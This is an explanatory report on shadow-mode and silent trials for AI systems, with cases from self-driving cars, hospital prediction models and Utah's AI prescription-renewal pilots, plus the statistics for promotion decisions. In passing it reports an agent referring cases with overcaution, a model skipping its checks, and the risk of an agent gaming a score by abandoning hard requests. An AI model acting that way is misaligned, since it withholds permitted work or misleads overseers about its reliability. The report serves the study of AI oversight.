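The study covers 6.1 million miles driven with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles driven without them in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. Waymo counted 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, including very minor ones. Of these, 18 happened and 29 were simulated because an operator had prevented them. An airbag went off, or probably would have, in eight of the 47, and five of those eight were simulated. A collision rate based only on real crashes would have left out more than half of the contacts and most of the serious ones. Tesla's collision rates for supervised driving leave out collisions that the driver prevented.

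Schwall and colleagues call these simulations "informative, but not definitive". The model of human behaviour gives a single response to each situation, but a real driver might react half a second later and turn a near miss into a crash. Waymo built the model and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check how many of the 29 contacts depend on its settings. The model might also have missed some contacts. The simulation covers only a few seconds after each takeover, because predicting other people's behaviour for longer is much harder.

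A few seconds of simulation may be enough here because Waymo's software had been driving until the takeover. Its own earlier decisions had led to that situation, so only the end had to be simulated. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. In shadow mode the software never drives, so the simulation would have to start at the first difference and continue for the rest of the task.

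Waymo (2020) also replays many recorded drives through its software, and uses both methods along with other tests to decide whether a system is ready. The closest equivalent for the refund shop is plan approval. The agent works on a real case until a staff member refuses one of its actions, and the shop then simulates the next step or two to estimate what the refusal prevented.

### World models and what really happened

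Some developers now use world models, AI models that generate video of what a car's cameras would record after a given action. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that Waymo demonstrated one in 2026 that simulates a recorded drive along a different route. They argue that the usual way of using such models doesn't give a true counterfactual.

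Suppose a car approaches an intersection, and two seconds later a red car comes out of a side street. A developer wants to know what would have happened if the first car had accelerated. The usual method gives a video model the new action and the footage up to the decision. That footage doesn't show the red car, so the model may generate a realistic video in which the side street stays empty. That outcome is plausible in general, but here the red car was already on its way and would have appeared.

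A true counterfactual takes three steps: using the whole recording, including what came after the decision, to infer what the world was like; changing the action; and predicting the result in that same world. A real drive can't be rerun with a different action to get a correct answer for comparison, so Zhang and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, where the same scene can be. The usual method failed to match the correct video with both world models they tested. The result came much closer when they carried over what the original recording had shown and let the model fill in only the rest.

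The test assumes that other road users don't change their behaviour, which is reasonable for about a second, roughly a driver's reaction time. It doesn't address the harder problem of how people respond to the new action.

The refund shop can use the same idea. When it simulates what would have followed the agent's offer of a new table leg, it should give the simulator the facts it learned later, such as that the photo also showed a cracked tabletop, because the offer couldn't have changed the state of the table. A language model that gets only the conversation up to the offer might have the customer accept the leg and thank the shop, when the real customer would probably have written back to complain about the tabletop. The model should generate only the customer's reactions, and the simulation should end after a step or two.

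### Orders that never move the price

Traders can test a program by paper trading, in which the program receives real market prices and the software records its orders without sending them. Simple versions usually assume that each order goes through at the current price.

Suppose a stock's price is $50.00 and the program buys 10,000 shares, expecting to sell them for 5 cents more per share. The simulation records a profit of $500. In the real market, sellers might offer only 1,000 shares at $50.00, another 4,000 at $50.02 and the remaining 5,000 at $50.05. The program would pay $330 more than the simulation assumed. If selling the shares costs it another $330, the profit of $500 becomes a loss of $160. Other traders may also notice the large order and change their prices, and the recorded prices don't include that reaction.

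With an order of 100 shares, the simulation would be nearly right, because the order is too small to move the price. Similarly, in a shadow trial of refunds, one generous refund has no effect on the next customer's request, so the shop can judge that decision from the log. But if the agent approves thousands of doubtful claims, customers may tell each other that the shop pays without checking, and more doubtful claims will arrive. The shadow log can't show this, however many requests it contains, because those requests came from customers who were dealing with the staff. A small canary release might miss it too, if only a few customers deal with the agent.

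## Hospital AI tested silently before use

Hospitals have an easier version of this problem because most of the AI they test only makes a prediction, such as whether a patient is developing an infection. A hidden prediction can't change the patient's condition, so the record doesn't differ from what the model would have seen in use. A silent trial, the medical name for shadow mode, tests whether the prediction is right. But the prediction matters only if a nurse or doctor sees it and does something different, so later studies have to test what staff do with it. For a few systems, researchers have published on both stages.

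### How a silent trial runs

A typical silent trial has six steps:

1. The developers connect a finished model to the hospital's live records or scanners.
2. For each new patient, the model makes its prediction at the moment it would in real use, from whatever data have arrived by then.
3. The software stores the prediction where the treating staff can't see it, and they treat the patient as usual.
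4. Researchers wait for the outcome, such as a diagnosis or an operation, and record it. Anyone who has to judge the outcome should not know the prediction.
5. They compare the model's accuracy with its results during development, for all patients together and for separate groups.
6. The hospital decides whether to put the model into use, repair it and test it again, or drop it.

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, silently tested a model that predicts how long a child will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services in the first half of 2024, and clinicians could not see the results. If doctors had seen a forecast of four days, some might have planned the discharge for the fourth day, and the forecast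 would have come true partly because of that plan.

A silent trial can expose faults that a test on old records misses. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists some of them, including inputs that don't arrive reliably, delays, and more alerts than staff could handle. Old records, like those behind the AI Clinician's disputed results, are usually complete by the time a researcher opens them, while a live record at ten in the morning may lack a blood result that arrives at noon.

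### The Toronto kidney model

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. It often resolves without treatment, but some children have an obstruction that needs surgery. To find out which children need surgery, doctors usually repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also need tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. Researchers at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children trained a model to predict from the ultrasound images which kidneys would need an operation. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes their test of the model on new patients.

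The original data had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. On a random fifth of these, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, the surgeons treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit, and the AUROC fell to 0.50.

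| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys caught (sensitivity) | Other kidneys correctly cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial, 523 scans | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| With the child's age and the side of the kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with the image files converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
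| The same, retrained on both sets of data | Second silent trial, 711 scans | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model classified every kidney as obstructed. If the surgeons had relied on it, they might have sent every child for further tests or an operation.

The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks instead of 61, the balance between left and right obstructed kidneys had shifted, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the model recovered once the team saved the processed images as JPEGs and loaded them again. JPEG compression alters an image slightly, so the model may have come to depend on those alterations.

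The differences in age and side were real, and either would have been a believable explanation for the failure. The team found the true cause only because it tested each possible cause separately. A refund agent that reads customers' photos could have the same problem if the shop's website began saving them in another format. Its agreement rate would fall even though neither the customers nor the agent had changed.

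The team chose the repair by checking what worked on the same 523 scans, so the 0.85 is not a fair measure of the repaired model and a second silent trial was necessary. In that trial, 75 of the 711 scans showed kidneys that went on to need surgery. At the rates in the last row, the model would flag about 73 of these and about 293 others, so about four in five flags would be false alarms. Kwong and colleagues had accepted this in advance by setting the cut-off to catch 90% of obstructions, since they considered a missed obstruction much worse than a false alarm.

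They also compared the model's results by sex, side of the kidney, ultrasound machine and postal code. The model caught more than 90% of obstructions in every group that had any. The paper states that the model ruled out obstruction in more than half of the other kidneys in every group, but a table in the paper gives 48% for children with swelling on the left.

The model in this trial predicted whether a surgeon would operate. That decision depends on the surgeon's judgment and the family's wishes, so the model partly predicts the habits of one hospital. The published account ends with the second silent trial, so it doesn't show whether the repaired model helped any child.

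### A sepsis alert, from silent running to use

COMPOSER, a model developed at the University of California San Diego, was tested silently before it went into use. Every hour, it estimates whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours, and it marks cases unlike its training data as indeterminate. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) describe its introduction in the university's two emergency departments in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*.

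In the six months before the launch, a team of physicians reviewed the model's output in real time, and the developers repeatedly adjusted the model so that alerts would come at a useful moment and for the right patients. This silent stage seems to have been used mainly for tuning. Boussina and colleagues give no accuracy figures for it, so its results can't be compared in detail with those after the launch.

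From 7 December 2022, nurses saw the alerts when they opened a patient's chart. They could answer that they suspected no infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The last answer made up more than half of the responses, and nurses closed only 5.9% of alerts without answering. In earlier work, only about one alert in five was correct at the chosen setting. The nurses may have tolerated the false alerts because each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month.

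The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients from the 23 months before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. The share who died in hospital fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The main reported result is a larger fall of 1.9 percentage points, because a statistical model estimated that 11.4% would have died in those five months without the alert. This estimate is plausible, since the months were mostly in winter, when sepsis patients do worse. But it rests on less than two years of earlier data, and more than half of the claimed benefit comes from it. The claim that 22 more patients survived also depends on the estimate, and the number would be about nine if the earlier rate of 10.3% were the baseline.

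Staff at both hospitals gave the recommended set of sepsis treatments more often than expected, in 53.4% of cases rather than 48.4%, and an alert could plausibly save lives this way. But deaths fell significantly at only one of the two, a "safety net" hospital that serves many poorer patients. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor, but nurses probably did this for the patients who looked most ill, whom doctors might have treated quickly anyway. The study also didn't count the harm to patients without sepsis who got antibiotics because of a false alarm.

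A stronger design runs the silent and live stages at the same time. In *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (Sjövall and Persson, 2022), an intensive care unit in Malmö, Sweden, randomly assigned 305 patients to two groups. A sepsis algorithm ran for all of them, but staff saw its alerts for only one group. The group with hidden alerts shows how accurate the algorithm is when nobody reacts to it, and the difference between the groups shows what the alerts change. Because the groups are treated over the same period, seasonal changes affect both.

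The hidden group also solves a problem that begins once an alert works. Suppose a model gives 100 warnings in a silent trial, and 40 of the patients develop sepsis. After launch, it gives 100 warnings for similar patients, but doctors treat them early, and 15 of the 40 who would have developed sepsis never become seriously ill. Only 25 of the warnings now look correct, although the model hasn't changed and the patients are better off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes research on this effect and on how it can lead a hospital to retrain a working model. The retrained model could then learn to rate patients like those 15 as low-risk.

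### Alerts that staff ignore or trust too much

It is hard to find a published case in which a model passed a silent trial and then failed because staff ignored it or relied on it too much. Few hospitals publish results from both the silent trial and later use, so there may be unreported cases. Studies of alerts in use show how such failures could happen.

*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* quotes Bedoya and colleagues on an early-warning alert that required nurses to respond. Most nurses ignored it, so the software showed it again for the same patient. A silent trial could have measured how often the alert was right, but not how quickly nurses would stop reading it.

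Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for some hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluated the second version of the sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. With muting included, the model's AUROC score fell to 0.53, close to a coin toss. This is probably because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early. For example, a nurse might see an alert at 8 a.m., find nothing wrong and mute it for 12 hours. If the patient's condition worsens at 3 p.m., no alert appears. The study covers one regional health system, which had not adjusted the model to its own patients, so the score might be higher elsewhere.

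A silent trial of the same model could easily miss this, because staff receive no alerts to mute. In San Diego, the software paused COMPOSER's alerts for 8 or 12 hours depending on the nurse's answer, so any silent test had to assume an answer. A hospital can reduce the problem by applying its planned muting rules to the silent log and counting only the alerts that staff would have seen.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, is harder to measure. El Arab and colleagues' review includes one probable case with an imaging system in use, and a study in which a language model helped doctors read brain scans. The doctors' diagnoses became more accurate on average, but the model also led them to change some correct answers to wrong ones. A silent trial would have counted the model's errors without showing which of them doctors would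 have caught.

### What silent trials measure

In February 2026, a team led by Lana Tikhomirov published a scoping review of how researchers run silent trials and what they report. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), the team found huge differences in how researchers ran the trials and what they measured. Some researchers reported statistics of little use to a clinician, and others gave the bare minimum, without details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines for such trials.

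A project called CANAIRI is writing guidance on silent trials. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants the trials to become mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool. She was one of the Toronto researchers, so she has seen what a silent trial can catch, but she is not a neutral judge of the method. The project's founding commentary, *Artificial intelligence in context*, argues that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. Besides measuring accuracy, hospitals could use them to choose the cut-off for an alert, check how a tool fits into daily work, compare its results across groups of local patients and involve patients in the decision.

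The Toronto team timed the tool at under a minute per prediction, discussed it with clinicians and gave families a questionnaire. But any silent trial is limited in what it can measure about work. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that hidden output can't directly show whether a tool would save pathologists time, because they have to use it first.

Evidence from both stages is scarce for hospital AI in general. El Arab and colleagues searched four databases for studies of clinical AI after development and found only 18 that met their criteria. Their summary describes two, the Toronto study and one on blood cultures, in which a model ran on live patients while clinicians could not see its output. Their search was not designed to find every silent trial, so more may exist. Even among AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, fewer than 10% had support from prospective clinical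 trials, which follow patients forward in time, according to *Transforming sepsis management*.

### Language models

There appear to be few silent trials of language models in hospitals. In the clearest example, the San Diego group added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to COMPOSER to reduce its false alarms (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*).

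The older model still gives each patient a score. If the score is above 0.75, the software sends an alert immediately. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, where false alarms are common, the language model searches the doctors' notes for symptoms and test results. It answers each question three times and keeps the majority answer. A formula then ranks 19 conditions by how well they fit. For these patients, the software sends an alert only if sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection.

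The group first tested the system on records from late 2023. It then ran the system silently in both emergency departments from 1 May to 15 June 2024, on 754 visits, generating alerts without showing them to nurses. The system depends on notes, and the concern was that live notes are often unfinished, which could have worsened its performance.

| System | Data | Sepsis patients caught | Alerts that were right |
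|---|---|---|---|
| Older model alone | Old records | 72.9% | 22.6% |
| Older model alone | Silent trial | 70.8% | 25.1% |
| With the language model | Old records | 72.1% | 52.9% |
| With the language model | Silent trial | 70.8% | 58.2% |

Unlike in Toronto, the silent results matched the earlier ones. The two sets of patients came from the same departments only a few months apart, so less could have changed between them.

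The last column probably overstates the language model's performance. Shashikumar and colleagues write that they counted an alert as correct if the patient had sepsis and sepsis was among the top five conditions, but as a false alarm only if the patient didn't have sepsis and sepsis was ranked first. By that rule, an alert for a patient without sepsis would count as neither if sepsis was ranked third, although a nurse would have had to deal with it. They also included only patients whom the older model had scored above 0.5 at least once, so the share of sepsis patients caught leaves out any it never scored that high.

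Two physicians then reviewed 50 of the false alarms and agreed that in 31 there had been reason to suspect a bacterial infection, so the alert could still have been useful. Both were authors of the study, and they knew that an alert had fired in every case. The review included no patients without alerts, so it did not measure how often doctors suspect an infection in emergency patients anyway.

This system reads notes and raises an alert, but it isn't an agent that works through a task in several steps and orders tests or drugs. Hospitals have tested other language models more openly. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025), 28 physicians at a European university hospital had access to an assistant for a month, and 64% used it daily. A silent trial would not suit such a tool, because it needs a doctor to ask it questions.

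A language model that gives advice at a fixed point is easier to test silently. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, two small models received cancer patients' registration details and recommended treatments before specialists met to discuss the cases. A hospital could compare such recommendations with the specialists' decisions, as long as the specialists don't see them before deciding.

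### Correct warnings that nobody sees

A silent trial studies patients without offering them anything. Ethics boards often let researchers run one without getting each patient's consent. Both San Diego studies had a waiver of informed consent, but patients in the cancer study gave consent. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that in the United States a silent trial typically qualifies for a faster review, but the board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device, in which case further rules apply.

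The usual argument for a waiver of consent is that the trial doesn't change anyone's care. Asking for consent would also be difficult in an emergency department and would exclude patients too ill to answer. Of the 44 Toronto families who filled in the questionnaire, 68% supported the use of AI in their child's care. Those who didn't were worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt they knew too little about it. The families were asked about using AI in care, not about being studied without knowing it.

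A harder objection to silent testing is that some of the hidden warnings may be correct. In the San Diego trial, 139 patients had sepsis, and at a rate of 70.8% the system would have correctly warned staff about roughly 98 of them. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the same problem for randomized trials that hide one group's warnings. Researchers normally justify such trials by equipoise, meaning real uncertainty about which group will do better. Equipoise is harder to claim when staff could have acted on the hidden warnings.

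One answer is that these patients get the same care they would have had without the trial, and that nobody knows beforehand whether the warnings are any good. In Toronto, the first version's warnings would have been worse than useless. This argument weakens after several months of good results, because the hospital is then withholding warnings it has reason to trust. It should therefore decide in advance how long the trial will last and what result would end it.

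The harm is also smaller if the hospital silently tests a new version while staff keep using the old one. COMPOSER's original alerts went live in San Diego's emergency departments in 2022. If they were still on during the silent trial in 2024, nurses would have received many of the same warnings anyway. The drawback is that the patients' outcomes would then partly reflect the older alerts.

A hospital can also have someone watch the hidden output and step in. The physicians who reviewed COMPOSER's output in real time could have done this, though Boussina and colleagues don't mention what reviewers were supposed to do when they saw a convincing alert for an untreated patient. A rule could require the reviewer to check the chart and call the treating doctor if the chart itself shows clear danger. The researchers would have to report those patients separately, because the hidden warning would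 have affected their care.

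## How much shadow evidence justifies letting an agent act

The refund shop has to decide whether its 1,000 shadow cases are enough to let the agent act. The experts found ordinary errors on both sides, such as refunding a lamp that the customer had broken. Suppose the agent made no serious errors, meaning it never tried to pay the wrong person, pay twice or refuse someone injured by a product. The shop still needs to know how often the agent might make one in future.

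### What a clean record rules out

If an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, its chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, it would get through 300 cases cleanly only about 5% of the time. A shop that sees 300 clean cases can therefore rule out rates above 1%, if it accepts the usual 5% risk of being wrong. The general formula for the highest rate that remains possible is:

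p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean cases | Serious error rate still possible | Serious errors a year at 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 13,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The shop's clean record is compatible with about 300 serious errors a year. The true number may be much lower, but 1,000 cases are too few to show that. If the agent makes one serious error in the trial, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so a rate of 0.47% is still possible after 1,000 cases. With two errors, the 3 becomes about 6.3.

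*Driving to safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their reliability. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the 275 million failure-free miles reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far.

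Showing that the cars are better than people takes much more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) gives RAND's estimate as 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but objects that such estimates use a statistical approximation that is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which doesn't need the approximation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release.

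The refund shop has an easier task, because it gets 3,000 requests in about 11 days. Collecting cases takes almost no effort, but someone also has to judge whether the agent's decisions were right.

### Why 1,000 cases can be worth far fewer

The 3/n rule assumes that every case is independent. If a faulty batch of lamps leads to 200 requests, the agent will probably treat them all alike, so they provide little more evidence than a handful would. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each group of similar ones and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 1,000 requests come in groups of 10 and ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The requests then count as about 270 independent cases, and the possible rate of serious errors rises from 0.3% to about 1.1%.

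A shadow log may contain no evidence about rare cases. If one request in 2,000 involves an injured customer, there is a 61% chance that a log of 1,000 requests includes none. Even if the log included three such requests and the agent handled them all well, its failure rate on them could still be as high as 63%.

Driving engineers need to test over enormous distances partly for this reason. An automated system for German highways would have to drive 6.6 billion kilometres to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver, according to *Literature Review on Maneuver-Based Scenario Description for Automated Driving Simulations* (Neis and Beyerer, 2024). Situations that push the system to its limits are rare, so engineers also simulate the critical ones directly. The shop can similarly write 60 requests from injured customers. If the agent makes no mistakes on them, its failure rate for such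 requests could still be as high as about 5%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of injury the writer thought of. Neis and Beyerer call the choice of scenarios the key challenge of the simulation method.

A team that keeps trying can also pass by luck. Suppose the shop requires 300 clean cases, and the agent's true rate of serious errors is 1%. The agent has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the team dismisses each failure as a one-off and tries up to ten batches of 300, the chance that at least one batch is clean is about 40%. A manager who hears only about the clean batch would wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1%.

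The calculation also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same, a point that Lorenzo Strigini, a software reliability researcher quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), makes about cars. A language-model agent rarely meets that condition for long, because the provider replaces the model, a developer rewords the instructions or the shop changes its refund policy. Any such change resets the count to zero. Even a helpful edit can do damage, as when Schabert and Peters' more exact procedures made a model both more accurate and more likely to skip its checks.

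The shop can still use the old log by running the new version on its 1,000 stored requests and asking experts to review only the ones where the decision changed. If there are 12, the experts can tell in an afternoon whether the change was an improvement. But if a developer keeps rewording the instructions until all 1,000 cases come out right, those cases can no longer serve as a test, so the new version needs fresh shadow cases too.

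### Rules written down before the trial

The shop can prevent much of this by deciding in advance what counts as passing. A legal article on Mondaq, which publishes law firm commentary, recommends putting the decision rules into the contract for an agent pilot. The contract would name the evaluator, test data, human baseline and measurement period, and specify which results the vendor may fix and retest and which pause or end the pilot. The move from pilot to deployment should not be automatic.

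According to the article, the contract should also cover excluded or failed transactions, since an agent could otherwise improve its score by giving up on difficult requests.

The shop can't require the agent to make no ordinary errors, because its staff make them too. In the expert review of 1,000 cases, the agent was wrong and the staff right in 35, while the staff were wrong and the agent right in 25. That gap could easily be chance. But the lack of a significant difference is a poor reason to promote an agent, since a trial with 30 cases would hardly ever show one.

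A non-inferiority test solves this by putting the burden of proof on the agent. The shop first chooses a margin, the largest amount by which the agent may be worse than staff. It promotes the agent only if the data rule out a larger gap. With a margin of 2 percentage points, the calculation is:

- Gap: (35 − 25) / 1,000 = 1.0 percentage point
- Standard error: √(35 + 25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.77 points
- Upper limit at 95% confidence: 1.0 + 1.645 × 0.77 ≈ 2.3 points

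The agent fails because the true gap could be as large as 2.3 points. If the gap is 1 point, the shop would need about 3,700 cases for the agent to have an 80% chance of passing. If the agent is exactly as good as the staff and disagrees with them as often as before, about 930 cases would be enough. Mistakes that the agent and the staff both make don't affect the gap, so experts only have to read the cases where the two disagree, roughly 260 of the 3,700.

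The shop may prefer separate margins, since a wrong refusal is worse than a wrong approval. Where the agent and staff disagreed, the agent made 25 wrong approvals and the staff made 15, so the upper limit on the gap is 2.0 points. Each made 10 wrong refusals, so the upper limit there is 0.7 points. The agent would pass with margins of 2.5 points for approvals and 1 point for refusals. Together, these margins are looser than 2 points overall, so the pass would be misleading if the shop adopted them after the agent failed the first test.

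Teams that want to check the results every day can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The shop chooses a serious-error rate it would accept, such as 0.1%, and one it would not, such as 1%. It then keeps a running score, starting from zero. With these rates, a clean case lowers the score by 0.009 and a serious error raises it by 2.3. Each step is the natural logarithm of the result's probability at a 1% error rate divided by its probability at 0.1%. The shop promotes the agent if the score falls to −2.94 and ends the trial if it rises to +2.94. These limits keep the chance of promoting an agent with a 1% error rate, or of rejecting one with a 0.1% rate, to about 5%.

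An agent without errors passes after 326 cases. One serious error extends the trial to 581 cases if no other follows, and two errors within the first 185 cases end the trial. Every failure stays in the score, so the team can't discard a bad batch. The test works best for errors that show up quickly, unlike an abused refund, which the shop may not learn about for 90 days.

### Separate counts for each type of action

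GitLab, a code-hosting platform that also offers agents, separates tools that make irreversible deletions from read and write tools. Under *Agent tool governance*, a feature still in beta, administrators set a rule for each category and user role, and the software applies it just before a tool runs. By default, GitLab allows reads and asks a person before any write or deletion. A project can tighten the rules of the group it belongs to but can't loosen them.

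These categories are a sensible start but too broad for promotion decisions, because a $40 refund and a $4,000 refund are both writes. Suppose that 600 of the 710 refunds the agent wanted to pay were for $50 or less, 110 were larger, and none involved a serious error. If all 710 are counted together, the rate of serious errors could be as high as 0.4%. If they are counted separately, it could be as high as 0.5% for small refunds and 2.7% for large ones, where a mistake costs most.

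Splitting actions into more types requires more cases, since each type needs its own record. If the shop also separated the refunds by product, country and reason, no group would ever reach 300 cases. It should split only where the consequences differ or the agent has to do something different. People can keep handling actions that are too rare to build up a record.

### Promotion rules in use

GitHub recommends one of the clearest published sequences of stages, but doesn't say how many correct previews a team should see before moving to the next stage.

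Bank regulators have required a minimum period of shadow running. In 2007, US regulators let the largest banks calculate their required capital with their own risk models, but only after running the new calculation beside the old one for at least four consecutive quarters. Even then, a bank's capital requirement could fall only in steps, to no less than 95% of the old figure, then 90%, then 85%. A full year covers seasonal changes that 1,000 cases from one month would miss. But four calm quarters are little evidence of how a model would perform in a financial crisis, however many loans the bank has.

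### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has set numerical requirements for AI agents that do medical work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a company that tests an AI product under agreed conditions. The telehealth company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such an agreement in January 2026. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

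Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against a national prescription network and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment or change a dose, and its list of 192 drugs excludes controlled substances.

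Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The first phase is a form of plan approval, and the second is a live run with full review.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in a medical journal, counts the review of the first 250 patients among the pilot's "meaningful safeguards". The review protects those patients, provided the reviewers are alert. It is weak evidence that later patients will be safe, because the serious error rate could still be 1.2% even if all 250 cases pass without a serious error. Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in the first year. For 20,000 patients, a 1.2% rate would mean 240 serious errors.

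The drugs also differ greatly in risk. The list includes vitamin E and five drugs that the agreement classes as blood thinners or similar. If requests were spread evenly over the list, six or seven of the 250 patients would need one of those five. Even after seven cases without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 35%.

Published accounts of the rules don't match. Fortune reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category, or 2,250 reviews across the nine categories on the list. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check of 10% of cases, while the agreement requires a review of all of them. For 1,000 patients, if the reviews find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3% with the 10% check and 0.3% with the full review.

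The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. The phase descriptions also don't mention any result that would move the agent back to an earlier phase. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

In May 2026 the state released results for the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of all the cases where the agent recommended it.

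The second review could only raise the figure, because nobody re-reviewed the 91% that the first physician had accepted, and a second physician might have objected to some of those. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. They judged the renewals on the information the agent had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it should have asked. The state has since started an independent review.

The agent passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the physicians found 31% of these referrals overly cautious, or about 9% of all cases. Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help patients, but the published agreement rates would then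 describe an older version of the agent. In the journal commentary that TechTarget cites, Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the state refused and found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". But the state dropped two drugs from the list and set up a working group with the board. Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with a physician approving each renewal.

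Utah announced three more pilots on October 5, 2026, with stricter rules. Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels for acne, including first prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) lists three stages: review beforehand for 100 patients, review afterwards for 400, and then monthly checks of at least 10%. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

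Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, to advance a phase, Nolla must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops", patients who should not get the drug at all. Pass marks make it much harder to explain away a disappointing result. But a 95% threshold must also specify whose judgment counts. Doctronic would have failed with 91% if only the first physician counted, but passed with 97% if a second opinion also counted.

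The other condition is a weak test if few unsuitable patients apply. If there are five among the first 100, an agent that misses one hard stop in ten would still have a 59% chance of catching all five. Nolla could strengthen the test by adding invented patients who should be refused and counting them separately.

August AI, another of the new pilots, will renew existing prescriptions from an initial list of about 148 drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI will start with the lower-risk drugs and that outside evaluators will check the products. This is promotion by type of action, which Doctronic's agreement lacked. Utah still doesn't vouch for any of these systems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, grants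 12 months of relief from certain state rules and specifies that this is not an endorsement.

### Whether shadow results should be the main gate

Some developers treat the shadow stage as the main test before deployment, as *The Integrator Advantage* and *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* do, but GitHub considers previews too weak a test when the write itself could go wrong.

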